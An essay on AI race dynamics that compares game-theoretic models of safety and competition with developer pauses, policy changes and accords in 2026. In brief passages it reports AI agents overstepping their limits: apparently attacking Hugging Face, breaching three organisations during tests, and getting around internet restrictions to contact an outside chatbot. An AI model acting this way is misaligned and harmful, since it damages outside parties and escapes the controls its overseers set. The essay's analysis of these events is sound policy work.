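In the original model, a larger lead always makes the leader more careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find exceptions to this. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time. Each can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that knows more can get the same performance with less risk.

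A follower waits if it doesn't much mind losing or has little chance of winning, so a large lead is safe in those cases. But a follower that badly wants to win will gamble on inferior technology if the technology has a reasonable chance of working. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. The risk falls if the follower catches up, because it can then compete using technology it understands better.

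The two models differ because catching up changes only a team's position in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it also brings knowledge of how to use the technology safely. An AI developer that steals a finished AI system gains its abilities without most of that knowledge, so Armstrong and colleagues' model may describe it better. A developer that catches up through its own research is closer to Stafford and colleagues' model. In both models, more enmity between teams never makes the race safer.

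### How safety research can speed up a race

Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, two states with low enmity always use their most powerful technology if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, they can both hold back from using it fully. Research that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because the states would start using the technology fully. Further improvements would reduce the risk, since the states would already be using the technology as much as they could. When enmity is high, states are more willing to take the risk, so safety research helps more reliably.

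*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder version of the same effect. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on better AI. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all, but a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

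Gan sets the model's parameters so that the companies devote half of their computing power to improving AI. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to improving AI from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

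*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms while safety knowledge rises at a steady rate. The firms face no risk as long as their AI stays at or below the level that this knowledge can handle. Above that level, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low and *pace* if it is high, meaning that a leader that gets too far ahead of safety stops and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

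Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow five percentage points a year faster than pacing. Both would be better off pacing if racing brought more than about a 5% yearly risk of disaster. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms that pace can then advance faster without risk. Gan's model has no risk-free speed, so better safety research mainly makes going faster less dangerous. Which result applies to AI depends on whether developers can identify a level of ability that is safe.

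The models also give different results on openness, for a similar reason. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can affect only that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can respond. Pacing becomes harder to sustain in their model if firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

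### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic provides the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

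Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a developer with close rivals will do this. But the change is evidence about what Anthropic was willing to promise, and it doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a pause it would otherwise have made.

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

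On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

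OpenAI went further in September, saying by the 25th that it would pause other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent in training that, on 20 September, got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

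OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says this was because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer dares to stop. But most of them followed an accident or a failed test, and a company has selfish reasons to stop using a system that ignores its limits. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also hold back when the risk to their own profits is high enough. The pauses therefore show that developers will stop for a danger they can see, but are weaker evidence that they would stop for one their tests might have missed.

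### What the pauses cost

OpenAI remained among the leading developers despite the August pause. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and four days later the model shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), a ranking based on many tests. OpenAI had also limited the losses from its August restrictions on Astra by moving most of the freed computing power to other models.

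Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, was ahead on the same index by 29 September. OpenAI announced its pause in the week of that launch, so the pause can't explain why OpenAI was behind on launch day. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more, because OpenAI gave up a chance to respond in October. Investors don't seem to have expected a collapse. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes an attempt to raise money at well above the March valuation of $852 billion, though it doesn't report a completed sale.

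Anthropic's experience is harder to interpret. It dropped its pledge in February and led the index in September, but nobody can tell how it would have ranked if it had kept the pledge. Its pause in August was also narrower than OpenAI's.

Even if the race models are right, a short pause should barely reduce a company's chance of winning. On Gan's figures, if one of three evenly matched companies arrives two weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 32.5%. If it slowed as much as would be best for the three companies together, it would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance would fall to about 1%. The pauses of 2026 were much closer to the two-week delay, so they don't show that a company could slow down for years on its own and still compete.

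One company would not achieve much by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, the other two companies would reduce the share of computing power they devote to better AI from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If all three slowed equally, the risk would fall to 6%.

### Attempts to slow down together

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, calling for a collective slowdown to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. This fits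 the race models, since admitting evaluators puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Critics of government intervention replied that it might mainly protect the leading companies. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

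On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

Gan expects audits to leave the race as fast as before, though they might still make it less dangerous. If audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in his model would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a binding rule on speed to the same safety effort would lower the risk to about 4%.

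These percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tries 25%, and the common rule then lowers the risk to about 4%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10%, although the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, Gan couldn't reproduce the race he assumes. The ideal common rule is also extreme, cutting the share of computing power used for better AI to 0.06%. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that the companies' total computing power keeps doubling every six months.

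A rule that covered only American companies would leave China free to continue. After a summit between the two countries' presidents, the United States announced on 25 September that both countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either side to slow down.

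*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states might accept limits out of self-interest. In its model, the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the value of winning. Suppose that two equally strong states could both hold back, but that racing would bring a 15% risk of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If winning is worth an extra 0.2, each state can expect 0.9 if both hold back, while racing would bring it 0.85 even if it were sure to win. If winning is worth an extra 0.6, each can expect only 0.7 if both hold back, and racing may be tempting.

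The leader can also give the follower a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Nuclear states made a similar bargain when they offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

Any such agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for this, along with ways to pause particular AI research in a data centre. They warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except its favourite.

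Outside evaluators could do part of the checking, as METR did when it estimated Anthropic's pace. An agreement on speed might work despite redactions like Anthropic's if rivals trusted the evaluators to see everything and report only whether a company had kept to the limit.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Fudenberg and Koh note that the group, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, has outlined how the threat of sabotage might keep the United States and China cooperating. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses, also includes a milder policy in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. In the example, this policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

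### How much safety work a lead buys

Without an agreement, a leader can pause only as long as its lead lasts. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much a pause would reduce risk, assuming that safety research continues during the pause and that each year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. The table shows the risk if there is only one developer and it pauses at the start of the 18-month takeoff.

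| Length of the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% |
| 3 months | 66% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 40% |

The last figure is an assumption. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce the 40% figure from the AI Futures Project's example, and the other figures follow from that choice.

A pause is less valuable when the company pausing has rivals. Suppose three companies each account for a third of the danger. If only the leader pauses for six months, the total risk falls from 75% to about 70%. The leading American companies seem to be only weeks or a few months apart, while the best Chinese models are roughly six months behind. One American company pausing alone may therefore have only weeks before a rival catches up, but if all the American companies paused together, they might have half a year.

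A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk to 40%, but one halfway up Gan's scale of ability lowers it only to about 67%. The later pause helps less because some of the danger has already passed and people have to spend the year with a more dangerous system. But Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. If that research depends on studying advanced systems, or if those systems can do much of the work, a later pause could be better.

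AI labour could let a developer do more safety research during a short lead. If AI did 90% of the research instantly, a three-month lead would allow as much progress as 30 months of human work. If people had to do half of the work, for example because they couldn't trust the AI to check its own successors, the same lead would allow only six months' worth.

### Evidence from release decisions

Companies could show directly whether competition makes them less careful. For each new model, they could record which safety tests they planned, how long they expected the tests to take, which they shortened or dropped, and when they believed a rival would release its next model. An outside auditor could compare these records across companies without publishing them.

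Surprise launches would be especially informative. If a company tends to cut its remaining tests soon after a rival's surprise launch, competition is probably the cause, since the company's own model has not become any safer. Auditors could also compare companies by their distance from the leader. *Racing to the Precipice* fits the industry better if companies almost level with the leader cut the most tests, while Stafford and colleagues' model fits better if capable companies further behind cut more.

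The pauses of 2026 could also show how rivals respond when one company slows down. In Gan's model with three companies, when one slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Auditors could check whether Anthropic and Google changed the share of computing power they gave to research while OpenAI's training was paused.

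Anthropic could make its policy easier to test by stating in advance how many months' lead it would count as significant. If it then had that lead, found its safeguards inadequate and still didn't pause, close competition could no longer explain the decision.
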